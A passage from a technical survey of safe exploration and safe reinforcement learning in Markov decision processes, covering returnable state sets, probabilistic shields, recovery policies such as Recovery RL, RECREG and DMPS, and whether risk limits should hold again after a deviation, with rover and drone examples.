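| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

Without a constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater. A constraint of 0.98 that used the average model without the correction did just as badly. No policy could guarantee a return. The comparison comes from a single area that contains a trap. On ground without traps, a constraint could only slow the rover down. The results for 0.70 also show how much the strictest setting reduced exploration.

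### Building up the set of states with a way back

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) avoids the large linear program by treating whether a state is safe separately from whether the agent can get back from it. The paper assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads but does not know the values of a safety feature r(s), such as steepness, which must stay above a threshold h. The agent can take noisy measurements of this feature, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth functions, estimates its values at places the agent has not visited.

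The agent begins with a small trusted set of states that are known to be safe and connected with each other. A new state joins the set if it passes three tests:

- **Believed safe.** Some trusted state s′ satisfies l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h. Here l(s′) is a cautious estimate of the feature at s′, d is the distance between the states and L is the fastest rate at which the feature can change. If the estimate is 3 above the threshold and L is 2 per metre, every state within 1.5 metres passes.
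- **Reachable.** One action leads from a trusted state to the new state.
- **Returnable.** A path leads from the new state back to the trusted set, and every state along it is believed safe.

The algorithm finds the returnable states with an operator that looks one step back. If S is the set of states believed safe and B is the set to return to, then

Ret(S, B) = B together with every state in S from which one action leads into B

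Applying the operator to its own result adds the states that are two steps away, then three, and so on until nothing changes.

Suppose a rover moves along a line of five positions. All five are believed safe, but only position 1 is trusted so far. The rover can move one position in either direction, except from position 5, which is at the bottom of a crater and has no way out.

| Round | States with a known way back to position 1 | Reason for the addition |
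|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | already trusted |
| 1 | 1, 2 | 2 leads to 1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 leads to 2 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 leads to 3 |
| 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | none, as 5 leads nowhere |

Only position 2 is also one action away from position 1, so the trusted set grows to 1 and 2. Positions 3 and 4 join in later updates, but position 5 never does, although it is harmless in itself. If the safety of position 3 were uncertain, position 4 would also stay out, because the only way back from it leads through 3.

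The agent visits the trusted state whose safety value is most uncertain, considering only those where a good measurement could add new states to the trusted set. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, the agent never visits an unsafe state and eventually finds the entire area it can safely explore, up to a set accuracy.

The proof holds only if every action has one known outcome. When the inspection drone is off course, no action is certain to bring it back, so an operator that requires certainty would never add the off-course state. Accepting any action that succeeds with probability 0.95 would not solve the problem, because the risks of single steps add up. With random outcomes, the planner has to compute v(s) for the whole way back.

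### The crater test and what it leaves out

Turchetta and colleagues tested the algorithm on a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars with a hill too steep for the rover to climb and a crater it could enter but not leave. They used one-metre squares instead of 20-metre ones. They assumed that the rover could climb slopes of up to 30° but treated anything steeper than 25° as unsafe.

Within 525 rounds, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach, without entering the crater. A version that did not check for a way back soon got stuck. A version that ignored steepness crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted a forbidden climb. A third version kept both safety tests but did not choose its measurements to enlarge the trusted set. It stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

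Turchetta and colleagues used a narrower confidence margin in these runs than the proof requires, because guaranteeing safety for the whole run would have made the rover very cautious. They chose the margin for safety in each round, much as Moldovan and Abbeel did in their experiments. They also had to tune the statistical model to the terrain. The rover had no accidents, which is encouraging evidence about the method, but the proven guarantee did not cover these runs.

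Missions usually have a purpose other than mapping an area, so *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Wachi and Sui, 2020) adds an unknown reward, such as scientific value. The agent first enlarges the trusted set, then collects as much reward as possible inside it. Wachi and Sui prove that, with high probability, the resulting policy is close to the best safe one.

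Exploring every safe corner can waste most of the mission, so they also give the agent a rule for stopping early. The planner assumes low rewards inside the trusted set and high rewards in places outside that might still turn out to be safe. If the best plan stays inside even under these assumptions, further exploration is not worthwhile. On a 40-by-30 grid of Martian terrain with randomly generated rewards, the methods earned the following shares of what a fully informed agent could earn:

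| Method | Share of reward |
|---|---|
| Turchetta and colleagues (mapping only) | 0.34 |
| Wachi and Sui, full exploration first | 0.49 |
| Wachi and Sui, early stopping | 0.78 |
| Wachi and Sui, practical variant of early stopping | 0.81 |

No method took an unsafe action. The practical variant accounts for how likely each state is to be safe, but it has no proof of near-optimal reward. All the methods still assume that actions have deterministic outcomes.

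### Safe places to wait

In these exploration problems, the surroundings stay still while the agent moves. Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát (2020), in *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events*, consider surroundings that change by themselves. An underwater vehicle collects samples in an area that ships cross, and it is destroyed if a ship runs into it. The vehicle's actions are deterministic, but any possible combination of compatible events may follow each one.

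They call a state safe if no sequence of events alone can turn it into a dead end, a state from which the goal is unreachable. The vehicle can wait in a safe state indefinitely. To cross dangerous water, it needs a robust plan, a fixed series of actions that works whatever the ships do. For example, a vehicle that needs five steps to clear a ship's route can cross if the ship needs eight steps to reach it.

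To find robust plans, the planner records the facts that events could have made true or false by each step. It allows an action only if no event could have removed a condition the action needs. This check is pessimistic and may miss some workable plans, but every plan it accepts is robust. The vehicle carries out the longest part of its plan that is certain to end in a safe state. If there is no such part, it looks for a robust detour to the next safe state, or waits and tries again.

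The other test was a game in which platforms shrink, vanish and reappear. Chrpa and colleagues ran each method 100 times on six versions of each problem:

| Method | Success, underwater vehicle | Success, platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Replan when the next action is blocked | 49–98% | 1–24% |
| Replan after every event | 47–93% | 0–15% |
| Retreat to a safe state when danger is near | 80–100% | 83–100% |
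| Robust plans between safe states | 100% | 100% |

A vehicle that starts in a safe state is guaranteed to be in a safe state again after each part of its plan, but it may never reach the goal. If the only route crosses three shrinking platforms in a row, no fixed series of actions is certain to succeed, so the planner waits forever, although an agent that could step back at the right moment would get across. The designer also has to specify the safe states beforehand, and they have to lie close together. Where they are far apart, Chrpa and colleagues suggest using an MDP to maximise the chance of success.

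### Keeping a backup plan while searching

Some machines have to act before they can plan all the way to the goal. In real-time search, the planner looks a limited distance ahead, commits to an action and continues planning while the machine moves. It can easily steer the machine into a dead end just beyond the part it has examined.

*Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, 2018) introduced search methods that can guarantee safety if the problem has certain properties. One of them, SafeRTS, tries to always have a backup plan for reaching a safe state. The user supplies the test for safe states, which should identify states from which the goal is likely to be reachable. This definition of safety is weaker than the one Chrpa and colleagues use, and the backup plan is only as reliable as the user's test.

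Searching for backup plans takes time the planner needs to find a good route. In *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search*, Cserna, Gall and Ruml (2019) change the order of the work so that the planner first examines everything it can within the time limit and only then decides which states need a backup plan. They prove that this order is more effective. Remembering dead ends found earlier also helped slightly.

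In one of their tests, a simulated flight among obstacles, the difficulty of returning to safety varied with altitude. At altitude 3, 95% of states were safe and reaching one took about 4 steps. At altitude 19, only 6% were safe and reaching one took about 32 steps. A planner with little time per move may therefore fail to find a backup plan even where one exists.

### Irreversible actions worth taking

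The main objection to requiring a way back is that many useful actions are irreversible. A probe sent to land on another planet may never take off again. The drone has the same problem if "home" means only "on course". It finishes 80% of its inspections and cannot resume the flight afterwards, so inspecting has a return chance of 0.2 × 0.99, or about 0.20. Requiring a return chance of 0.95 would therefore rule out inspections, which are the drone's job.

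Defenders can reply that a final goal belongs in the safe set. Including "finished" raises the chance to 0.998. Chrpa and colleagues' definition goes further, because it depends on whether the agent can still reach the goal, not on whether it can return to where it started. Under that definition, a probe may leave Earth permanently without entering a dead end.

The reply works well for a task with a known end, but an explorer often has no final goal that the designer can name in advance. Turchetta and colleagues' rover will stay out of the crater even if the most valuable rocks lie at the bottom. Its operators could declare the crater floor a final goal, but the safety constraint would then no longer stop the rover from driving in on the first day and losing the rest of the mission. They would also need a path constraint, such as "map the plain before entering the crater".

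Lowering δ permits some irreversible moves without specifying which ones. But the requirement treats a rover stuck in a crater the same as one smashed on the rocks, even though the stuck rover can still send back data. Moldovan and Abbeel note that their method can handle several constraints at once, each with its own level. A designer could accept a return probability of 0.70 and separately keep the probability of leaving a set of harmless states below 1%. The rover could then take a one-way trip to a place where it can keep working, while the stricter limit would still apply to a fall.

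## Recovery policies and shields that take over from the task policy

In most planning methods, one policy both pursues the task and keeps the system safe. A designer can instead have a task policy pursue the goal or reward while a second component estimates the risk of each action the task policy proposes and takes over if the risk is too high. This second component may be a shield, which blocks or replaces single actions, or a recovery policy (also called a backup policy), which steers the system out of danger over several steps. Many designs use both.

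### The case for two components

Most of these designs come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy by trial and error from rewards. The program may break a limit while still learning, but a separate component that already has a good estimate of the risk can block dangerous actions from the first trial onward.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, argue that a single policy for both task and safety also learns the task less well, because the task requires wide exploration while safety requires little. With two policies, a designer can train each with a standard algorithm. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, note that a shield works with any task policy. A drone's owner could therefore retrain the drone for a new structure and keep the same shield if the hazards are the same.

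The safety model can also be much smaller than the full model. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward for inspecting each of 40 corridors. The full model has to record which corridors the robot has inspected, and there are about a trillion possible combinations. This record doesn't affect the risk of a collision, so the safety model can leave it out. In the experiments in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, leaving out such information made the model at least ten orders of magnitude smaller.

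### A probabilistic shield, step by step

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, built shields from rules in temporal logic. A classical shield of this kind permits an action only if the system can still avoid harm with certainty, so it blocks a one-in-a-billion risk as firmly as a sure crash. In 2018, Jansen and colleagues proposed a shield that uses probabilities:

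1. **Model the hazards.** In a warehouse, these are the other vehicles. The designer records how often they turn or carry straight on in similar situations and uses the frequencies as probabilities.
2. **Compute the risk after each action.** For action a in state s, this is risk(s, a) = Σⱼ p(j | s, a) × m(j), where m(j) is the lowest achievable probability of harm from state j.
3. **Compare each action with the safest one.** With a threshold δ between 0 and 1, the shield permits a if δ × risk(s, a) is no greater than the risk of the safest action in s.
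4. **Block the other actions.** The learner chooses among those that remain.

The shield stores the risks in a table, so each check is a quick lookup. With δ = 1 it permits only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it permits every action. The safest action always passes, so the machine always has at least one action available.

When the inspection drone is off course, pressing on has a risk of 10% and recovering has a risk of 1.25%. A threshold of 0.2 blocks pressing on, because 0.2 × 10% is more than 1.25%, while a threshold of 0.1 permits it. Above a threshold of about 0.125, the drone always recovers and crashes on 0.25% of flights. Below it, a task policy that minimises flight time always presses on and crashes on 2% of flights, so no threshold gives a crash rate equal to the owner's limit of 1%.

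Comparing actions with the safest one keeps the shield useful when every action is dangerous. But if one action has no risk, such as staying on the ground, any threshold above zero blocks every action that has some risk. Heck and colleagues also tested an additive threshold, which avoids this problem by limiting the difference in risk instead of the ratio.

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man and on service robots in a warehouse. The shielded learners violated safety less often, found better policies and needed orders of magnitude fewer training episodes.

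### Why single checks do not add up to a limit

The shield checks each action as if the machine will act as safely as possible afterwards, but the task policy may take another risk at the next step. Suppose a drone can fly each of the ten legs of a flight carefully, with a 0.1% chance of a crash, or quickly, with a 0.2% chance. The lowest possible risk for the flight is about 1%. With a threshold of 0.8, the shield permits any action that keeps the remaining risk within 25% of its minimum. The drone can then fly the first seven legs quickly, which raises the risk of the whole flight to about 1.7%, or 70% above the minimum.

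Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can both guarantee a limit on the overall probability of failure and permit every safe policy to run unchanged. In a version of their example, a gust blows a drone left or right with equal probability, and each side has a shortcut that always ends in a crash. The overall crash probability may not exceed 50%, so a policy may take the shortcut on one side but not both. The shield observes only the side where the drone is. If it permits both shortcuts, a policy that takes both will always crash, and if it blocks one, it interferes with a policy that takes only that shortcut and stays within the limit.

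A shield therefore depends on an assumption about how the policy behaves on the paths the shield does not observe. Heck and colleagues' pessimistic shield uses the worst case. It guarantees that the risk limit holds, but in their tests it permitted the same actions as a classical shield. Their optimistic shield uses the best case and adds up the extra risk along the observed path until the allowance is used up. It gives a weaker guarantee and blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions. They also build shields from logs of earlier decisions. These shields keep the guarantee and permit more actions as the log grows, but they may need a very large log.

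### Carrying the remaining allowance in the state

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, obtain an exact limit by making the task policy divide its risk in advance. They replace each state s with a pair (s, q), where the safety level q is the highest probability of harm that the policy may still incur. At the start, q equals the overall limit. Along with its action, the policy chooses a level α(j) for every possible next state j. The levels have to satisfy two conditions:

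Σⱼ P(j) × α(j) ≤ q

α(j) ≥ β(j) for every j

P(j) is the probability of arriving in j under the chosen action or mixture of actions, and β(j) is an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk from j. The first condition prevents the policy from assigning more risk to the next states than its current level allows. The second rules out levels that no policy could meet. The arithmetic resembles that of Chow and colleagues' allowances, but the policy can give the same state different levels on different visits.

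With a starting level of 1%, the drone can again have a level of 5% when it is off course. If it sets aside 1% for a return to its course, it can press on with probability 0.376, as before. It could instead set aside only the minimum of 0.25% and press on with probability 0.43, but it would then have to recover after every later deviation. Both policies take 1.51 minutes on average.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any policy that depends only on the pair (s, q) stays within the limit. This includes an untrained policy that acts at random, so the guarantee holds throughout training. If β is exact, the best policy in the enlarged model is also the best of all policies within the limit. They compute β with the two-sided form of value iteration, because the guarantee requires an upper bound. Their method requires knowing all the transition probabilities that affect safety.

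In one test, an agent had to cross a bridge over lava on a grid of 400 cells. It moved in a random direction 4% of the time, and its chance of falling into the lava had to stay within 1%. An unshielded learner immediately settled on the most direct route, which was too risky. The shielded learner took much longer to find a safe route but stayed within the limit throughout. In a Pac-Man test, the safety model had over 100,000 states even without the coins. Two standard methods that build the constraint into the learning procedure also learned to be safe, but they earned much less reward across the tests.

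### Learning when to hand over control

A robot that works from camera images usually has no table of transition probabilities. Recovery RL therefore learns the risk from experience. Its estimate Q for action a in state s approximates

Q(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) × γ × E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here c(s) is 1 if s violates a constraint and 0 otherwise, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ is a discount factor. The robot takes the task policy's action if Q is at most a threshold ε. Otherwise the recovery policy, which learns to minimize Q, chooses the action.

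The discount factor γ and the threshold ε limit risk, but they also determine how early the recovery policy takes over, because discounting makes distant accidents count for less. In the first navigation test, γ was 0.8 and ε was 0.3. If a collision is certain in five steps, an accurate Q is 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, which is above ε, so the recovery policy takes over. At six steps, Q is about 0.26 and the task policy keeps control.

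Before the robot begins learning its task, it needs examples of violations. Thananjeyan and colleagues produced them deliberately by steering robots into the nearest obstacle or adding random errors to the movements of a gripper near a stack of blocks. They recorded 20,000 steps, including 363 with violations, for a task in which the gripper had to pull out one block without toppling the others. The method performed much worse without these examples, but 1,000 recorded steps were enough for good results.

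Recovery RL was compared with other methods by the ratio of successful tasks to constraint violations. Its ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks. On a surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles, it was three times as high, although each method had only three runs. The ratio does not show how many violations occurred or whether their rate was acceptable, since 10 violations in 100 successes score about the same as 100 in 1,000. Recovery RL has no formal safety guarantee, and the robot can still violate constraints while its risk estimate is poor.

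### Measuring risk by what the backup policy can achieve

Recovery RL estimates the risk of the combined system, including the task policy's future choices. A task policy that acts recklessly early in training can therefore make a harmless action look dangerous, and the recovery policy then intervenes too often. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) instead uses the probability of harm if the backup policy takes over immediately after the proposed action. The probabilistic safe set for an action contains the states in which this probability is below a chosen level. As the backup policy improves, the shield can permit more actions.

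RECREG trains the backup policy with an undiscounted cost of 1 for reaching an unsafe state. As with Geibel and Wysotzki's measure of risk, the policy with the lowest expected cost therefore also has the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state.

Safety rules can refer to past events if the state includes an automaton that tracks them. In one test with the Atari game *Seaquest*, a submarine had to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver, and the automaton needed 31 states to count the steps. The backup policy therefore had to learn to reach the surface in time.

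Each step t has a risk budget εₜ, and the budgets sum to at most the overall limit ε. The shield permits a proposed action only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below εₜ. Goodall and Belardinelli state a theorem that the risk of the whole run then stays within ε under any task policy, provided the backup policy alone would keep it within ε from the start. Each permitted action, together with the backup actions that follow it, adds less risk than its step's budget.

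The proof doesn't cover runs that begin with the backup policy in control. Suppose the limit on total risk is 10%, with 5% allowed for each of two steps. If the first step has an unavoidable risk of 9%, the shield rejects the task policy's action and the backup policy acts. If the system survives, the shield may permit an action with a 4% risk at the second step. The total risk is then 0.09 + 0.91 × 0.04, or about 12.6%. A similar argument still shows that the total stays below twice the limit, and a designer could restore the original limit by reserving part of it for the initial risk.

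RECREG has three modes. The first uses known transition probabilities, so the shield works from the first training episode. The second estimates the probabilities from experience, and the third learns the risk directly, as Recovery RL does. For the second mode, Goodall and Belardinelli prove a guarantee that applies once the learner has tried every action in every state often enough. With 400 states, a horizon of 10 steps and a tolerance of 0.1%, the main factor in their formula for the required number of tries is 40 billion for each action in each state, so the proof has little bearing on training of realistic length.

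In most tests on small models, RECREG reached the required safety by the end of training. The exceptions were mainly larger models. RECREG's mode for known probabilities was also compared with the shield by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues. One of the tasks was media streaming, in which a controller has to keep a data buffer filled without using its fast mode too often.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG: reward | RECREG: safety | Hamel-De le Court and colleagues: reward | Hamel-De le Court and colleagues: safety |
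|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | 0.96 | −21.4 | 0.951 | −26.0 | 0.990 |
| Bridge crossing | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.000 | 0.93 | 0.978 |
| Coloured zones with bombs | 0.99 | 26.3 | 0.997 | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Small Pac-Man | 0.99 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.966 | 0.993 |

Each method fell slightly short of the requirement once, by an amount that chance could explain. RECREG earned more reward in every task, although in theory the other shield loses no reward. Goodall and Belardinelli, who worked on both methods, attribute this to the many combinations of actions and safety levels that the other shield's learner has to explore. The opposite happens with the inspection drone, whose model is small enough to solve exactly. Pressing on has a 10% risk, which is above any step budget under a 1% limit, so RECREG always recovers and averages 1.75 minutes instead of 1.51.

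### Planning the recovery at run time

A backup policy that ignores the task can keep a machine safe but leave it stuck. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, identifies this fault in an earlier method, model predictive shielding. Before each action, the earlier method simulates that action followed by several steps of a simple backup policy, such as full braking. If the simulation ends in a safe standstill, the state after the action is "recoverable" and the machine takes the action. Otherwise it brakes, even if it could easily drive around an obstacle.

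Their own method, DMPS, keeps this test but plans a better way out. It searches for the series of actions that maximises

reward over the next n steps + γⁿ × Q(sₙ, aₙ)

and passes only through recoverable states. In this formula, Q is the task policy's estimate of all later reward, starting with action aₙ in state sₙ. The machine carries out the first action and then checks again. If the search finds no plan, the machine brakes.

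To measure the loss from interventions, Banerjee and colleagues define recovery regret. In a state where the shield intervenes, the loss is

V\*(s) − Q\*(s, b)

where V\* is the highest achievable future reward and Q\*(s, b) is the future reward if the machine takes backup action b now and acts optimally afterwards. Recovery regret is the average of this loss over the states that the machine visits, with zero for states without an intervention.

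Under mild assumptions and with unlimited search samples, the regret from planning n steps ahead is at most a constant times γⁿ, where γ is the discount factor. Planning deeper reduces the effect of errors in the estimate of later reward, because that estimate is weighted by γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, the weight is 0.59 for five steps and 0.12 for twenty, but with γ = 0.99 it is still 0.95 for five steps. The time a thorough search takes also grows exponentially with n.

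Banerjee and colleagues tested DMPS with n = 5 on 13 simulated control problems. In the hardest, two thick circular walls with small openings rotated around the goal. For a robot with direct control of its acceleration, the older shield intervened 240 times per episode, and the average total reward was −0.9. With DMPS, there were 24 interventions and the average reward was 13.0. Over all the problems, DMPS intervened 76% less often than the older shield, and the reward was 29% higher. The older shield did slightly better on a standard problem with a car on a hill. When DMPS intervened, planning took 0.4 seconds per step in unoptimised code, which may be too slow for a fast vehicle. The method also assumes a perfect model in which every action has one outcome.

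### How the designs differ

All of these designs intervene before the system enters a state labelled unsafe, and none is built to bring it back from one. In Recovery RL's tests, a violation ended the episode. If the inspection drone's designer labelled "off course" as unsafe, a shield based on the probability of harm could not rank the drone's actions after a gust blew it off course, because the harm would already have happened. The designer should therefore label only "crashed" as unsafe, so that the shield acts after the drone has left the safe set but before it crashes. Vermaelen and Holvoet's planner does act in unsafe states, but only if one step can restore safety.

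Limiting the risk of a crash does not require the drone to return to its course. To require this, the designer can use an automaton with a deadline, as in the *Seaquest* test. On the other points, the designs compare as follows:

| Design | Are the dynamics known? | Does the guarantee cover training? | Loss of task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jansen and colleagues | yes, or estimated beforehand | no overall limit | depends on the threshold |
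| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | yes, where they affect safety | yes | none in theory, but slower learning |
| Thananjeyan and colleagues | no | no guarantee | small in most tests |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, known model | yes | yes, if the limit also covers the initial risk | unused step budgets |
| Goodall and Belardinelli, learned model | no | only after enough experience | unused step budgets and early errors |
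| Banerjee and colleagues | yes, without random outcomes | yes, with no violations | smaller with deeper planning |

The strongest guarantees during training all require a known model, because a learner without one has to discover some dangers by experience. Offline examples let the learner get part of that experience in a supervised setting. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, combines a probabilistic shield with a learned model.

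### Switching back and forth

A system can get stuck alternating between its task policy and its backup policy. The task policy moves the system toward the goal, the backup policy moves it back, and the task policy then proposes the same action again. This happened with the older shield in Banerjee and colleagues' tests. In many cases the shield intervened more often as training went on, because the task policy explored less and went straight for the blocked opening. Repeated recovery can also be dangerous, because the small risk of each round trip adds up.

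One remedy is to let the task policy learn from interventions. Recovery RL records each outcome as if the proposed action had caused it, even when the recovery policy acted. The task policy can then learn which proposed actions lead to a detour. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task. DMPS records a large penalty for the rejected action and adds the planned action as a training example.

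Goodall and Belardinelli object that relabelling does not stop a task policy from proposing unsafe actions that seemed rewarding early in training. RECREG instead gives every blocked action a value of zero. Their proof that this works assumes rewards are never negative. If the drone's reward were minus its flight time, a value of zero would make a blocked action look better than any permitted one, so the designer would have to adjust the rewards before using RECREG.

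Step budgets limit the total risk from switching, but they can make the shield very strict. For endless runs, Goodall and Belardinelli suggest budgets that shrink with the square of the step number. With an overall limit of 1%, the first step gets about 0.6%, and the hundredth gets less than one in a million. Their less wasteful alternative keeps a running balance, subtracting only the immediate risk at each step and then adjusting for the system's survival so far.

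### When the recovery policy fails

A violation can occur because the recovery policy takes over too late or not at all, or because it takes over but cannot prevent the violation. Thananjeyan and colleagues counted how often the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. In the block task, it was in control for 95–98% of violations, depending on how it chose its actions. With a second robot arm moving through the workspace, the share was 27–55%. On the surgical robot, the share was zero, so the risk estimate had failed to detect the danger every time.

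They suggest that a robot could call a human supervisor when the risk estimate is high. This could have helped in the block task if the person had enough time to react. It would not have helped the surgical robot, which had no warning. The designer of that robot would need a better risk estimate or a lower threshold, which would cause more unnecessary interventions.

A better recovery policy can partly make up for a poor risk estimate. In the block tasks, a recovery policy that planned ahead with a learned model did much better than one that reacted directly to the current state. Thananjeyan and colleagues think planning compensated for errors in the estimate. DMPS uses braking as a second fallback when its search fails, because the machine can always brake from a recoverable state, but an aircraft may have no equivalent of braking to a standstill.

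Designs with a known model count the backup policy's own failures as part of the risk. The drone's 1.25% risk after a deviation includes the 1% chance that the recovery manoeuvre ends in a crash. A shield can therefore refuse an action before take-off if even the best recovery would be too unreliable, but once the drone is off course, the shield can only choose the less dangerous of the two actions.

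## Must the safety limit hold again after a deviation?

After a gust blows the inspection drone off course, even the safest policy leaves it with a 1.25% chance of crashing, and the owner accepts only 1%. Whether this breaks the limit depends on when the limit applies. Some planners apply it once, to the risk of the whole flight calculated at take-off, while others require the remaining risk to stay within the limit in every state the drone could reach.

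### What a limit from the start allows

The drone can crash only when it is off course, and a fifth of its attempts to inspect take it there. For any policy that depends only on the present state,

r(on) = 0.2 × r(off), so r(off) = 5 × r(on)

The fastest policy under the 1% limit has a risk of exactly 1% at take-off, averaged over all attempts. Four attempts in five end the flight with no danger, so the policy meets the limit even though its risk is 5% in the one in five that leaves the drone off course.

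The rarer the deviation, the more risk the limit allows after it. If only 5% of attempts led off course, the drone could press on every time it strayed, with a 10% chance of then crashing, and the risk for the flight would be 0.5%. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) likewise warn in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* that a limit set at the start may become unreasonably loose in states the system seldom reaches.

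The owner may not mind. Someone who counts crashes per flight gets the promised 1%, and further recoveries would cost time that the owner has chosen not to spend. The table compares the fastest policies under different requirements:

| Requirement | Risk at take-off | Risk once off course | Expected minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% at take-off | 1% | 5% | 1.51 |
| At most 2% in every state before a crash | 0.4% | 2% | 1.70 |
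| At most 1% in every state before a crash | no policy | no policy | – |
| Lowest achievable risk | 0.25% | 1.25% | 1.75 |

A limit of 5% in every state would give the same policy as a limit of 1% at take-off, so here the two sides could agree on a policy by choosing different numbers. This works because the drone has only one kind of deviation. With several kinds, a limit at take-off makes the planner spend time wherever a minute prevents the most crashes, while a limit in every state caps the risk after each kind, however much time that takes.

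### When the limit becomes stricter along the way

A limit set at the start can also be too strict later on. Chong and colleagues analyse an example that Moshe Haviv published in 1996. A system moves with equal probability into a bad branch or to a state where it can choose between two options. In the bad branch, it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in undesirable states. One of the two options earns $10 per step. The other earns $20 per step but puts the system in undesirable states 10% of the time. The expected share of time in undesirable states may not exceed 12.5%.

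The $20 option breaks the limit, because 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15. The system must therefore take the $10 option. If it had started in the choice state, it could have taken the $20 option, because that option's share of 10% is within the limit.

In an MDP without constraints, an optimal policy is also optimal from every state that it reaches. This is Bellman's principle, and Haviv objected that the constraint violates it. Chong and colleagues show that a form of the principle survives if the limit changes on the way. The allowance r in the choice state has to satisfy

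0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × r = 0.125

so r is 0.05. The policy is optimal for this reduced limit, and they describe the missing 0.075 as already spent.

They concede that this may not satisfy Haviv. A system in the choice state has avoided the bad branch, yet the time it might have spent there still rules out the better option. This violates Alexander Shapiro's criterion of time consistency, which requires that decisions not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen. Chong and colleagues conclude that a constraint should cover only what the decision-maker controls. No policy can change the 20% in the bad branch or how often gusts hit the drone.

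### The least unsafe action where the limit is out of reach

In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki (2022) want the limit to hold in every state where it can. In such a state, the agent chooses the best-performing action that meets the limit. If no action meets it, the agent chooses the least unsafe action and ignores performance. They have systems such as self-driving cars in mind, and they allow only deterministic policies so that people can explain each decision.

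Under a 1% limit, the drone then always recovers. The rule always returns a policy, but the limit doesn't constrain the drone in the states where it is in the most danger.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar rule for its shield. The shield normally allows every action after which the system can stay safe for the next h steps with high enough probability. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest action and any that are close to it in safety. To keep the computation manageable, the shield's calculation leaves out the risk that the system has already taken.

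### Why the rule may never settle on a policy

Lee and colleagues found that standard methods can fail to carry out this rule. These methods start with a trial policy, estimate the risk of each action assuming the agent follows that policy afterwards, and then choose better actions. Repeating these steps should eventually produce a policy that no longer changes.

Their counterexample has two ordinary states, a failure state and a goal. In state 1, the agent can move left or right. Moving left leads to failure with probability 0.7 and to state 2 with probability 0.3, and moving right swaps these probabilities. From state 2, the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.3 and otherwise returns to state 1. Each step costs 1, and the chance of failure may not exceed 85%. Moving left always has the lower expected cost, largely because it usually ends the run immediately.

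| Policy that the agent follows afterwards | Estimated risk of moving left now | Estimated risk of moving right now |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Always left | 0.89 | 0.73 |

If the trial policy is "always right", moving left appears to meet the limit, so the method switches to "always left". Under that policy the risk of moving left is 0.89, so the method switches back to "always right", and the cycle repeats forever.

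Both estimates are correct. Moving left once and then always moving right has a risk of 82%. But an agent that returns to state 1 faces the same choice with the limit reset, so the argument for moving left once more is as good as before. If the agent moves left every time it is in state 1, its risk is 89%.

The failure probabilities in this example are far higher than any designer would accept, but the same thing can happen with a limit of 1%. Suppose that half of a drone's attempts to dock have to be repeated. A quick attempt has a 0.8% chance of a crash and a careful one 0.1%. One quick attempt, followed by careful ones if needed, has a total risk of 0.8% + 0.5 × 0.2% = 0.9%, which meets the limit. A drone that repeats this calculation before each attempt always chooses the quick one and crashes 1.6% of the time.

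A randomised policy or a policy with memory would resolve the counterexample. The randomised policy would move left with probability 0.82 on each visit, giving a risk of 85%. The policy with memory would move left only on the first visit. Lee and colleagues rule out both because they consider only deterministic policies that depend on the present state alone.

### Tests that an action must keep passing

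The proposed solution makes the constraints recursive, so an action must pass every earlier test as well as the present one. In the counterexample, moving left passes the first test but fails the second, so it stays forbidden from then on and the method settles on "always right".

A single wrong estimate could then forbid a good action forever, and early estimates in a learning system are often little better than random. Lee and colleagues therefore order the tests by how many steps ahead they look. The one-step test asks only how likely the action is to cause failure immediately, which doesn't depend on any later policy. The two-step test assumes the policy that the one-step test produced, and so on up to N steps. An action remains available if

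estimated risk within n steps ≤ θ for every n from 1 to N

where θ is the limit. In the counterexample, the estimated risk of moving left is 0.70 for one and two steps, 0.847 for three and four, and 0.878 for five. The fifth test rules it out.

The result is stable but cautious. "Always right" fails with a probability of 59%, although the limit allows 85%, and the agent gives up the one move to the left that it could safely make. The guarantee covers only N steps, so a machine that runs longer needs a larger N or a check that the set of permitted actions has stopped changing.

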